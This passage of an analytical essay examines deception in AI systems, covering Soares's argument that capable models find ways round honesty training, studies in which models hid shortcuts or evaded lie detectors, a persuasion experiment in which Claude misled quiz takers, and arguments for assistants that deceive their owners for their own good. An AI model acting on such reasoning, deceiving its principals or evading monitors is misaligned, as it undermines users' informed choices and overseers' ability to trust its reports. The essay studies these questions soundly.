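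A good manager also drafts reports, predicts how readers will react and chooses the best draft, and none of these steps contains the forbidden thought. But the client now believes the project is on time, and the AI chose the report because of how she would respond to it. If she had been certain to continue anyway, the AI might have chosen a plainer report, so this could count as deception even on the intention-based definition.

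Soares argues that deceptiveness isn't a simple property of a thought. For example, a misleading report will keep a client paying, and that is a fact about the client. An AI that is good at finding and using helpful facts will tend to use that one too, unless it cares about something that rules it out. Training can block the misleading plans that developers know about, but a better problem-solver will find more. Suppose that training blocks each misleading plan with 99% probability, independently of the others. If an AI thinks of ten such plans, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If it thinks of a hundred, the chance is about 63%.

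Other researchers replied that training might make an AI want to be honest, rather than just block certain thoughts. A person may look for ways around her fear of flying, but not around her love for her children. An AI that wanted the client to understand her own project would use its problem-solving to move news of the delay to page one. Nobody knows whether rewards and penalties produce such a wish, as at least one of these researchers admitted.

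Defenders of Soares answered that a wish to be honest is hard to instil through penalties. A child who touches a hot stove can easily tell what to avoid, but an AI penalised for a misleading report has to work out whether the penalty was for the false impression, the order of the pages or getting caught. While working this out, it may notice that the penalties interfere with its other aims and look for a way around them.

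Another reply was that some goals also specify how they should be achieved. A pupil who wants the highest possible grades may cheat, get caught and end up with worse grades than a pupil who wants high grades without cheating. Training that punishes cheating often enough could favour an AI with the second kind of goal. Soares's critics also argued that the question is partly one of degree. An AI will deceive people if it has a goal, deceiving them would serve that goal, and nothing stops the AI from finding and following a plan to do so. Experiments could measure how often all three conditions hold.

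Some evidence fits Soares's view. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that penalising a model for openly stated shortcuts made unstated ones more common. In FAR.AI's experiment, some models learned to evade the lie detector instead of learning not to lie. But in both cases, the behaviour became hidden because training rewarded whatever escaped the penalty. Neither experiment tested Soares's prediction that an AI will find its own workaround while working on a problem, even if training never rewarded that workaround.

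The report about the roof is also hard to catch with current tools, because nothing in it is false. Lie detectors in general have this limitation, according to research on Anthropic's alignment blog. They score assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

Tice and colleagues' results are more encouraging for the critics. Their good examples showed AI systems turning down a tempting option and explaining why. This is closer to teaching a preference than to blocking a thought, and the effect carried over to questions that the examples didn't cover. But their models were small and only had to choose between two options written for them, so they had no chance to invent a third. Scientist AI avoids the problem in another way, since a predictor with no goal has no reason to look for ways round obstacles. But the problem returns as soon as someone adds an agent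 on top of it to run the building project.

### What else would go

If developers did find a way to remove the ability to deceive, the losses measured above would be a poor guide to what else the model would lose, because none of those experiments removed that ability. O'Brien and colleagues removed some knowledge of biology, and Tice and colleagues changed a tendency. Neither team's tests of general ability included spotting lies, writing fiction or anticipating fraud, so the losses people worry about most are still suppositions.

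Removing a model's ability to deceive would probably make it somewhat worse at spotting lies. To suspect that a seller is hiding a car's crash, a buyer has to see what the seller would gain by denying it and how he might word the denial. The seller needs the same knowledge to write a misleading advert. In Anthropic's published experiments, larger models were generally better at detecting lies, and simply asking a large model about a statement often worked better than using a model specially trained to detect lies. This suggests that spotting lies depends on a broad understanding of people and the world. Removing that understanding would harm much more than lie detection. But a model might keep the understanding and lose only the ability to turn it into a plan, a step at which Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed. Such a model might still spot lies perfectly well, though nobody has tested this on a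 model that can't lie.

Fiction would be harder to keep. In *Othello*, Iago persuades Othello that his wife is unfaithful, largely by hinting and pretending to hold back. Shakespeare had to invent hints that would work on Othello, though he wasn't deceiving anybody himself, since the audience knows what Iago is doing. An AI that couldn't work out how to mislead Othello couldn't write those scenes, except by copying them from someone who could. An AI that could write them would have much of what it needs to mislead a real husband in the same way. Honesty training might also damage fiction by teaching a model to refuse to write any speech that contains a lie. Researchers could easily measure that by asking for the same scenes before and after the training.

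Removing an AI's ability to deceive would most limit its usefulness to a bank's fraud team. The team tries to think of scams before criminals do, which means planning a deception from start to finish, including what to say to a nervous customer who calls to check. An AI that could not deceive could still compare payments with a list of known scams, but it would be little help with new ones.

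## Which deceptive human tasks should the goal of AGI include, and how could it leave some out?

People can do many tasks that involve deception without misleading anyone who hasn't agreed to it. A poker player's opponents expect her to bluff, and a bank's fraud team plans scams so that it can stop real ones. Developers could therefore leave fraud and undercover work out of the goal of AGI and still include nearly everything else people do. They could also keep those tasks but limit where a system may carry them out. The choice depends partly on whether a machine should ever deceive someone for a good reason, which researchers have disputed for more than 25 years.

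### Four kinds of task

Covert deception succeeds only if someone who hasn't agreed to it ends up with a false belief. A swindler needs his victim to trust him, and an undercover detective needs the gang to think he is a car thief. Covert deception isn't always wrong, since a general also uses it when he stages a feint.

Agreed deception, as in poker and stage magic, also succeeds by producing a false belief, but the person deceived knows that others may mislead her about a certain matter and can walk away. The agreement covers only that matter. Poker players accept bluffs about cards, but they haven't accepted marked cards or an opponent who is secretly a program. Unlike a magician's audience, which agrees to be fooled for an evening, a widow who pays a medium to contact her husband hasn't agreed to be deceived.

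Other tasks involve depicting or detecting deception without misleading anyone. For example, a novelist writes a convincing liar, and an investigator finds a forged invoice.

In the remaining tasks, such as selling and negotiating, deceiving may help but is optional.

| Kind of task | What counts as success | Examples | Could a system match people without deceiving anyone who hasn't agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
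| Covert deception | A false belief in someone who hasn't agreed | Fraud, undercover work, military feints | No |
| Agreed deception | A false belief in someone who has agreed | Poker, stage magic | Yes |
| Depiction and detection | A convincing story or a correct finding | Fiction, fraud investigation | Yes |
| Optional deception | A sale, a deal or a vote | Selling, negotiating, campaigning | It depends how much the lies add |

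The same job can involve agreed or covert deception. For example, a company might hire testers to phone its staff and trick them into revealing their passwords. This deception is agreed if the staff consented to occasional tests when they joined, and covert if only their boss consented. A list of occupations would therefore be a poor way to include deception in a goal or exclude it, because the distinction depends on what the person being deceived knows.

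### Claude against paid persuaders

Optional deception is the hardest kind to classify, since nobody knows in advance how much an honest worker loses by being honest. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) provide some useful data in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 people through Prolific and assigned 888 of them to take a quiz. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader during the quiz, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

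For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and told only the persuader which. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker picked the answer they argued for, whereas people in most earlier comparisons had little reason to try. The questions included trivia, forecasts (such as whether the S&P 500 would rise by a certain day) and questions with an invented wrong answer, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*.

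| The persuader argued for | Quiz takers followed Claude | Quiz takers followed a human | Correct answers with Claude | Correct answers with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 89% | 85% | 82% | 78% |
| The wrong answer | 46% | 35% | 55% | 62% |

People working alone got 70% right. Claude's misleading advice therefore cost quiz takers about 15 percentage points and the humans' about 8, so Claude did roughly twice as much damage. (The share who followed a persuader doesn't exactly match the share of right or wrong answers, probably because even the persuaders didn't know how the forecasts would turn out.)

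These figures allow a rough estimate of what honesty would have cost Claude. Suppose it had argued only for right answers and stayed silent whenever its assigned answer was wrong. Quiz takers would have picked the assigned answer 82% of the time on the first half of the questions. On the other half they would have picked it by their own mistakes about 30% of the time. The average is

(82% + 30%) ÷ 2 = 56%.

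The same calculation gives 58% for the paid humans, who argued for whichever answer they were given, and 64% for Claude as it actually behaved. So an honest Claude would have come within about two points of people who were willing to mislead. Nobody has run that experiment, and quiz takers might have drawn conclusions from Claude's silence. The human persuaders were also ordinary people rather than professional sellers. Still, the estimate suggests that a system somewhat better than people at honest persuasion could nearly make up for refusing to lie.

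Honesty would probably do even better with repeat customers. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the humans on the first question and lost about one point with each later question, mainly because of the questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders had no such drop. Liu and colleagues think people learned to discount Claude after seeing it confidently support something false. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with the humans' 14, and its frequent use of words like "absolutely" and "completely" may explain part of its advantage.

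A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found that it was also better than the humans at misleading people (35% against 28%), though not clearly better at steering them towards the truth. The researchers compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment, so differences between the two groups of quiz takers could have affected the result. Other studies have reached conflicting results on whether language models are more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of this conflict to differences in context, so Claude's lead in a ten-question quiz may be weak evidence of how well it could sell a house.

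Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' safety training didn't stop them from deliberately misleading people, but this is less surprising given the prompt. The researchers told the model that its partner had given "full consent" to a role-playing game, that lying was acceptable and "part of the fun", and that it should always pretend to be helping. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful". Because of how the researchers described the game, Claude may have treated covert or half-covert deception as agreed deception. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models can deceive people, but only weak evidence that they are inclined to.

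### The case for machines that sometimes deceive

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi predicted in *Artificial liars* (2000) that computers would deceive people in war and fraud, but also "for goodwill and in our interest". His abstract *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* makes the same argument and gives several examples.

One example is a database that holds secrets. Suppose a clerk without clearance asks where a navy ship is going. If the database replies that the destination is secret, the clerk learns that the voyage is worth hiding. A false but unremarkable destination would hide even the existence of a secret, and database designers already called such answers "cover stories". The database could instead refuse every question about every ship, which would keep the secret without a lie but make the database much less useful to honest clerks.

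Another example is a program that bids for its owner at an auction. She doesn't want it to offer the most she would pay if a lower bid might win. But a low bid isn't a lie, because a bid is an offer, not a statement of what the buyer thinks the item is worth. The auctioneer can also remove the reason to hide what she would pay, by having the highest bidder win but pay only the second-highest bid. Suppose the owner values a lamp at £100 and the best rival bids £80. Her program gets the lamp for £80 whether it bids £90 or £100. Bidding £70 would lose her the lamp, and bidding £120 could make her pay more than it is worth to her if a rival bid over £100. Her program can never do better than to bid exactly £100. Castelfranchi asks how to design rules that reduce the incentive to lie. Such rules suit auctions better than haggling over a used car, where no auctioneer sets the terms.

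His most troubling example is a personal assistant that misleads its owner for her own good, much as a doctor might play down a drug's side effects to avoid discouraging a patient. The patient may well recover faster, but she loses the chance to decide whether the side effects are worth it. The assistant's judgement about its owner's interests could also be wrong. Someone who wants this sort of help can ask for it. A man who is always late might tell his assistant to give him false starting times for meetings, and so agree to be deceived, at least about those times.

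The roboticists Wagner and Arkin (2011) made a similar case in *Acting Deceptively*. They built a robot that hid in one of three corridors and left false tracks, sounds or heat to mislead a robot searching for it. Their method accounts for how much each robot's results depend on what the other does and how far their interests conflict. In simulations, the hider escaped 78% of the time when it knew nothing about the seeker's sensors and 95% of the time when it knew all about them. With real robots, it escaped in 15 of 20 trials and failed in the other five because it knocked over the wrong markers or missed them.

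Their main example is a robot hiding from enemy soldiers, but they also suggest that a rescue robot may need to deceive a panicking victim to calm him or get him to cooperate. Their own method gives limited support for this, because the robot and the victim both want him out of the building. The robot could often calm him by telling him something true, such as how far away the stretcher is. It is harder if a trapped man asks whether his daughter got out and the robot knows she died. If it declines to answer, he may guess the truth. A good human rescuer might lie to him, and many people would think she was right to.

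In a 2017 Gizmodo interview about their chapter in *Robot Ethics 2.0*, Will Bridewell, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and the philosopher Alistair Isaac argued that robots need to deceive to get on with people at all. Isaac pointed to small talk, where someone who feigns interest in a colleague's football team is really showing interest in the colleague. Bridewell gave the example of the engineer in *Star Trek* who triples his repair estimates. This makes him look brilliant when he finishes early, but it also keeps his captain from making plans that a small delay would ruin.

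They also described how a robot could do it. The robot would need theory of mind, standing norms such as "be truthful" and "be polite", and what they call ulterior motives, which are goals that can override those norms.

Much of what they recommend doesn't need a false statement. A robot can ask how the match went without claiming to support the team, and an engineer can tell the captain that the repair should take two hours but that she should allow six. Listeners also discount a compliment if they know the speaker compliments everybody. Suppose half of all business plans are good, and an adviser praises every good one. If he praises no bad ones, his praise is proof of a good plan. If he also praises 60% of the bad ones to be kind, a praised plan is good only

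0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 63%

of the time. A friend who does this misleads a few people who know his habits. A chatbot that does it misleads everyone who asks about a business plan, and most of them don't know it well enough to make allowances.

In Isaac's best example, a murderer demands to know where his victim is hiding. A robot that can lie could send him the wrong way instead of only keeping quiet. It is hard to deny that the lie would be right. But a rule that allows it requires the robot to recognise murderers, and someone could try to make it lie to an innocent person by telling it that she was one. The example is a good reason to want a machine that understands when lying might save a life, but a weaker reason to let millions of copies of that machine decide for themselves who is a murderer.

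People outside the field accept some robot lies. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) describes a study in which participants judged three scenarios. They accepted a robot's lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. This gives some support to Bridewell and Isaac's view of kind lies. It also suggests that people reject deception that would stop them from judging how far to trust the machine.

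### The case for a stricter standard

Evans and colleagues (2021) argue in *Truthful AI* that AI systems should meet a higher standard of truthfulness than people do. Laws against fraud and perjury, and the shame of getting caught, limit human lying. But these safeguards depend heavily on judging what the liar knew and intended, which is difficult with a machine. Evans and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An assessor could apply this test without deciding whether the system has intentions. They also propose that institutions check systems before and after release, and raise the standard as the technology improves.

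The argument from scale is the most persuasive part of their case. A person who lies more often than average harms the people around her, whereas a developer who releases a slightly dishonest model puts the same fault in every copy. A strict standard is correspondingly valuable, because if people can rely on one model's statements, they can rely on those of all its copies.

The standard also has drawbacks. Someone has to decide which statements are false, and Evans and colleagues themselves worry that political interests could capture the institutions that decide and use them for censorship or propaganda. The danger is smaller for claims about the boiling point of water than for claims about the causes of a war. An institution could reduce it by judging only claims that have a clear answer, but it would then miss a lot of the deception that matters most.

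A standard for statements also misses deception that doesn't rely on them. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that a person who believes a robot has feelings and cares about her is a victim of deception even if nobody meant her to believe it. A tilt of the head or a sad face could be enough to convince her, without the robot ever claiming to care. Bridewell agrees that a robot is deceptive if it signals human-like emotions it doesn't have, though he thinks robots that work as nurses or guides will need to send such signals. On the intention-based definition used earlier, the robot hasn't deceived her, but its designers may have.

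Neither side has shown that its rule is best in every case. In most of the examples of helpful deception, the person could agree to it beforehand or a truthful answer would do nearly as well. The trapped father and the murderer are exceptions. They are reasons to build a machine that can deceive, and perhaps one that does so in rare emergencies, but they don't justify flattering people about their haircuts.

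### What the rules allow

Current rules are closer to Evans and colleagues' position than to Bridewell and Isaac's, although no rule forbids all deception. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers a chatbot that swindles pensioners but not one that falsely compliments someone's clothes.

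The Act also requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This would rule out a customer-service program that passed itself off as a human, even if it said nothing else false. The disclosure rule doesn't apply to systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crimes, and the Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so some undercover work and the general's feint are exempt. For deepfakes in evidently fictional or satirical works, a notice is enough, provided it doesn't spoil the work.

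AI companies have stricter rules for their own models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have. It says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone" it interacts with. This rules out even white lies, such as telling someone you love a present that you dislike, though Claude may keep its opinions to itself. Claude also should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know.

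These rules apply to sincere assertions, which a speaker offers as true, but not to performative ones, which both sides understand not to express the speaker's own view. Claude can therefore play a villain or argue a case it doesn't believe without breaking the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes a similar code for himself in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. He allows false words when everyone has agreed to them, as in a game of *Diplomacy*, and for a harmless joke if the truth comes out within a few minutes.

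In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rule against lying was a default that users could override, for example by asking the model to play a human character. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that they were similar in practice and that users could still override rules at that default level.

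The new Spec also answers Castelfranchi's point about well-meaning assistants. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model should instead point out what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to her. So an assistant may warn a user that she'll regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't pretend that the mail server is down.

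Both companies therefore allow deception that people have agreed to, and depictions of deception, but rule out most covert deception. They describe only how a model should behave, so they leave open whether a developer aiming at AGI should want the model to be able to deceive.

### Leaving covert deception out of the goal

The goal of matching people can be written as a condition. Let T be the set of tasks, s(t) the system's score on task t, and h(t) the score of the human reference group. The goal is

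s(t) ≥ h(t) for every t in T.

If T contains every human task, it contains fraud. A developer who doesn't want to build a competent fraudster could change the condition by removing the set C of covert deception tasks:

s(t) ≥ h(t) for every t in T except those in C.

This goal no longer covers "all tasks", and an honest developer would say so. It still comes close, because the system must match people at poker, fiction and fraud investigation, and at every task that doesn't involve deception. Definitions of AGI that require only "most" tasks already allow at least this many exclusions.

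Leaving a task out of the goal doesn't prevent a system from being good at it. An AI that can plan scams for a bank's fraud team and bluff at poker has most of what it needs to run a scam, whether or not anyone set that as a target. Removing C from T changes what developers aim for and test, so they may release a system skilled at fraud without knowing it. That is a good reason to test for the ability even if the definition doesn't require it.

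Optional deception causes another problem. If h(t) for selling houses is the average of all human sellers, it includes sales that some of them made by lying, and an honest system would have to match that figure without lying. A weightlifting federation that bans steroids has a similar problem with records set by lifters who took them, which it can solve by keeping records only for lifters who pass a drug test. Developers could likewise base h(t) only on sellers who followed the same rules as the machine. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, the fair comparison for an honest Claude would be a person who also stayed silent about wrong answers. By the same rough calculation, that person would score (78% + 30%) ÷ 2 = 54%, slightly below Claude's 56%.

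Checking compliance means checking the list, which is fairly easy for fraud but harder for borderline tasks. For example, someone has to decide whether "managing a client's expectations" belongs in C. A developer whose system was bad at negotiating could also call negotiation deceptive and leave it out of the goal, so an outside body should probably maintain the list.

### Testing only with people who agree

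A developer could instead keep covert deception in T but measure it only on volunteers. For example, actors could play the suspects in the detective's online conversations, and the human reference group would do the same exercise. The Turing test and the persuasion quiz already work roughly this way.

Whether this still covers "all tasks" depends on how well the exercise predicts success at real deception. Strictly speaking, fooling someone who has agreed to it is a different task from fooling someone who hasn't. A volunteer who expects lies will be more suspicious than a real victim. She may also be careless, because she stands to lose a few dollars instead of her savings. Testing the human reference group on the same volunteers makes the comparison fairer, but not completely fair, since suspicion could hurt people and machines to different degrees. In the quiz, for example, catching a falsehood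 made people distrust Claude but not the human persuaders.

Researchers can make the exercise much more like a real scam by asking for agreement well in advance. A volunteer might agree to let someone try to trick her at some point in the next three months, with a limit on what she could lose and a full explanation afterwards. By the time the message arrives, she may have stopped looking out for it. The company that tests its staff for weak passwords could already do this.

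Such tests measure whether a system can deceive, not how likely it is to. They also require the system to cooperate. An honest system should cooperate once it knows that the volunteer has agreed, but the testers have to tell it so. A criminal could give it the same assurance of "full consent" that Liu and colleagues used, then connect it to a stranger. Anthropic's rule requires both speakers to know that the words aren't sincere, and a model that relies on an instructor's word for what the other person knows is applying a weaker rule. A safer design would have the volunteer confirm the agreement to the system directly, perhaps through the testing company's own software.

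OpenAI's new Spec tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. This is sensible, since a model might be wrong about whether its situation is real. But a cautious model might hold back in a deception test in case the volunteer is a real victim, and testers would then underestimate what it can do.

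### Limiting the conduct instead of the ability

The remaining option keeps every task in T and adds a second condition:

1. s(t) ≥ h(t) for every t in T, when testers set the system the task;
2. d ≤ ε.

Here, among conversations outside agreed settings, d is the share in which the system deceives someone, and ε is a small limit, such as one in 10,000.

With this limit, the goal still includes all tasks if it concerns what a system can do. The system must be able to lie as well as people do when someone sets it that exercise, and be far more honest than most people the rest of the time. If the goal concerns the work a system actually does, some tasks are left out, because no system can run real undercover operations and keep to the limit. A police force that wanted a system for this work would need an exception, like the one in the EU's disclosure rule. The limit would also stop a robot from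 misdirecting the murderer, unless ε allowed for a few emergencies.

The condition fits the companies' current rules fairly well, since these also restrict insincere statements to settings that everyone understands. But it has the serious weakness that developers would deliberately keep an ability that would be dangerous if someone stole the model and retrained it, or if the model's honesty failed in a situation they hadn't foreseen. Dropping covert deception from T reduces that danger only slightly, for the reason already given, but it at least doesn't reward developers for making their systems better at deceiving people.

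Checking the limit takes a lot of work. Suppose auditors examine n conversations, chosen at random, and find no deception. If the true rate were ε, the chance of finding none would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below ε, they need this chance to be under 5%, so n must be about 3/ε. For a limit of one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 conversations with no deception found, or about 60,000 if they notice only half of the deceptions they read. A chatbot that has ten million conversations a day could pass this audit and still deceive people 1,000 times a day.

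The conversations also have to be real, because a system might behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. Reading them raises privacy questions, and auditors often won't be able to tell from the words alone whether the AI was deceptive. To recognise the building manager's report as deceptive, for example, an auditor would have to know that the client never read as far as page nine and that the AI expected this. Auditors also can't distinguish a falsehood told in a game from a lie unless they can find out what the other player had agreed to. They could learn more by interviewing a sample of users afterwards, asking what they had come to believe and whether they had expected the truth, and comparing their answers with the facts.
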